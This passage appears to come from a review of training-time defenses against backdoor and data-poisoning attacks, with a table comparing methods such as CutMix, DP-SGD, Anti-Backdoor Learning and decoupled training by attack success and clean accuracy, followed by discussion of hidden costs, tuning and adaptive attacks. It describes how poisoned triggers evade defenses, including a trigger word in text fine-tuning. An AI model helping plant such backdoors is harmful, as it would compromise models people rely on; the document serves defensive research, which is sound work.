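| CutMix | Borgnia and colleagues | Patch on 10% of a class, correct labels | 45.6% → 7.0% | 94.3% → 95.1% | No |
| CutMix | Borgnia and colleagues | Patch on a whole class, correct labels | 98.3% → 14.1% | 85.0% → 94.2% | No |
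| i-CutMix, no labels | Tejankar and colleagues | Patch | 34.5% → 4.9% | 70.6% → 75.6% | No |
| MaxUp with cutout | Borgnia and colleagues | Targeted, no trigger | 90% → 20% | 92.1% → 86.1% | Yes |
| L∞ adversarial training | Weng and colleagues | Patch, correct labels | 64.1% → 99.9% | 90.0% → 79.3% | No |
| DP-SGD, fine-tuning | Waheed and colleagues | Word in 67 texts | 98.9% → 3.6% | 95.8% → 94.2% | No |
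| DP-SGD, fine-tuning | Waheed and colleagues | Word in 3,367 texts | 100% → 97.3% | 95.8% → 93.8% | No |
| DP-SGD, from scratch | Borgnia and colleagues | Targeted, no trigger | 90% → 40% | 92.1% → 81.6% | Yes |
| DP-SGD, from scratch | Huang and colleagues | Patch | 100% → 14.6% | 94.9% → 44.2% | No |
| Retuned federated training | Lachnit and Karame | Chameleon | 72.3% → 12.3% | 88.9% → 84.7% | Yes |
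| Combined adversarial training | Gao and colleagues | Seven attacks | 97.2% → 2.4% | 94.4% → 81.6% | No |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Ten attacks | 95.7% → 2.5% | 91.2% → 92.1% | No |
| Feature shift tuning | Min and colleagues | 19 tests | 87.8% → 0.5% | 94.1% → 93.1% | No |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Li and colleagues | Ten attacks | 97.7% → 7.7% | 83.6% → 84.8% | No |
| Decoupled training | Huang and colleagues | Optimized trigger | 99.7% → 1.0% | 95.0% → 93.2% | Yes |
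| Victim and Beneficiary | Zhu and colleagues | Seven attacks | 92.5% → 0.7% | 94.7% → 94.1% | No |

Ranking these rows would be a mistake. Two of the four adaptive results concern attacks without a trigger. The nine-point accuracy gain with CutMix mostly reverses damage that the attack had done to the poisoned baseline. Li and colleagues used augmentation only when training their defended networks, which could easily account for the gain of about one point.

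Average attack success under the same defense can vary widely between studies. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, it was 7.7% on CIFAR-10 in the designers' tests, 21.6% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 61.2% in Gao and colleagues' tests. The attacks differed, and Gao and colleagues also set the loss threshold to 0 instead of 0.5. The program reverses an update only when the loss is below the threshold, and a loss is never negative, so their program never reversed one. Li and colleagues had also found that isolation worked poorly at that setting.

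### Costs that the averages hide

Most training data contain no backdoor, so the accuracy lost by applying a defense to clean data may matter more to a developer than any figure in the table. On unpoisoned data, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10, from 97.9% to 96.4% on traffic signs, and from 89.9% to 88.3% on part of ImageNet. The method always isolates 1% of the training images, so on clean data it unlearns ordinary ones.

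Rare classes could suffer more than these averages suggest. Decoupled training ignores the labels of the half of the images with the highest loss, which tends to include images of rare or unusual things. The network then has to infer labels for the classes it has learned least well. This is a prediction, because the main experiments on these three defenses report only average accuracy. However, the tightest training limits in the moderate-fitting experiments did cause this kind of harm.

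Training time varies widely too. Isolating images added less than 10% to training time on CIFAR-10. For decoupled training, Huang and colleagues estimate that the first stage needs about four times as much computation as ordinary training, the second 60% as much and the third twice as much. If those figures are per epoch, their CIFAR-10 schedule needs roughly four times the computation of a normal 200-epoch run. The Victim and Beneficiary method trains a second network that the developer then discards.

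The hardest drawback to see is tuning. Huang and colleagues tried DP-SGD at nine noise levels and, for each attack, reported the one with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success. A developer cannot do this without knowing the trigger. In one attack that used correctly labeled images, a noise level of 0.05 held attack success to 4.3% when 0.6% of the images were poisoned, but the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time at the same noise level when 2.5% were poisoned. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.3% and 81.3%, so a developer relying on it would have had almost no warning.

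Some defenses need less tuning than others. Decoupled training used the same filter in every test, and Wu and colleagues found that Anti-Backdoor Learning was not very sensitive to its main setting. Pruning methods, which delete suspect units from a trained network, were very sensitive to theirs.

### Free protection or stronger protection

The main advantage of incidental resistance is that it takes little extra work. A developer who already uses CutMix for accuracy gets its partial protection on every run, without having to suspect an attack or choose settings to defend against one.

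Deliberate defenses have larger and broader effects, and researchers have usually tested them on many more kinds of trigger, but not consistently against better-informed attackers. Li and colleagues, for example, left adaptive attacks to future work.

For data from a trusted source, defenses beyond the training choices that already improve accuracy are hard to justify. When strangers can contribute to the data and a backdoor would do serious harm, it seems reasonable to lose a point or two of accuracy and train for longer. The developer should then check how the added defense interacts with the other training choices. The strong augmentation in SimCLR helps decoupled training by damaging triggers before the network can learn them, but the same augmentation during the first 20 epochs of Anti-Backdoor Learning could hide the poisoned images that the method needs to find.
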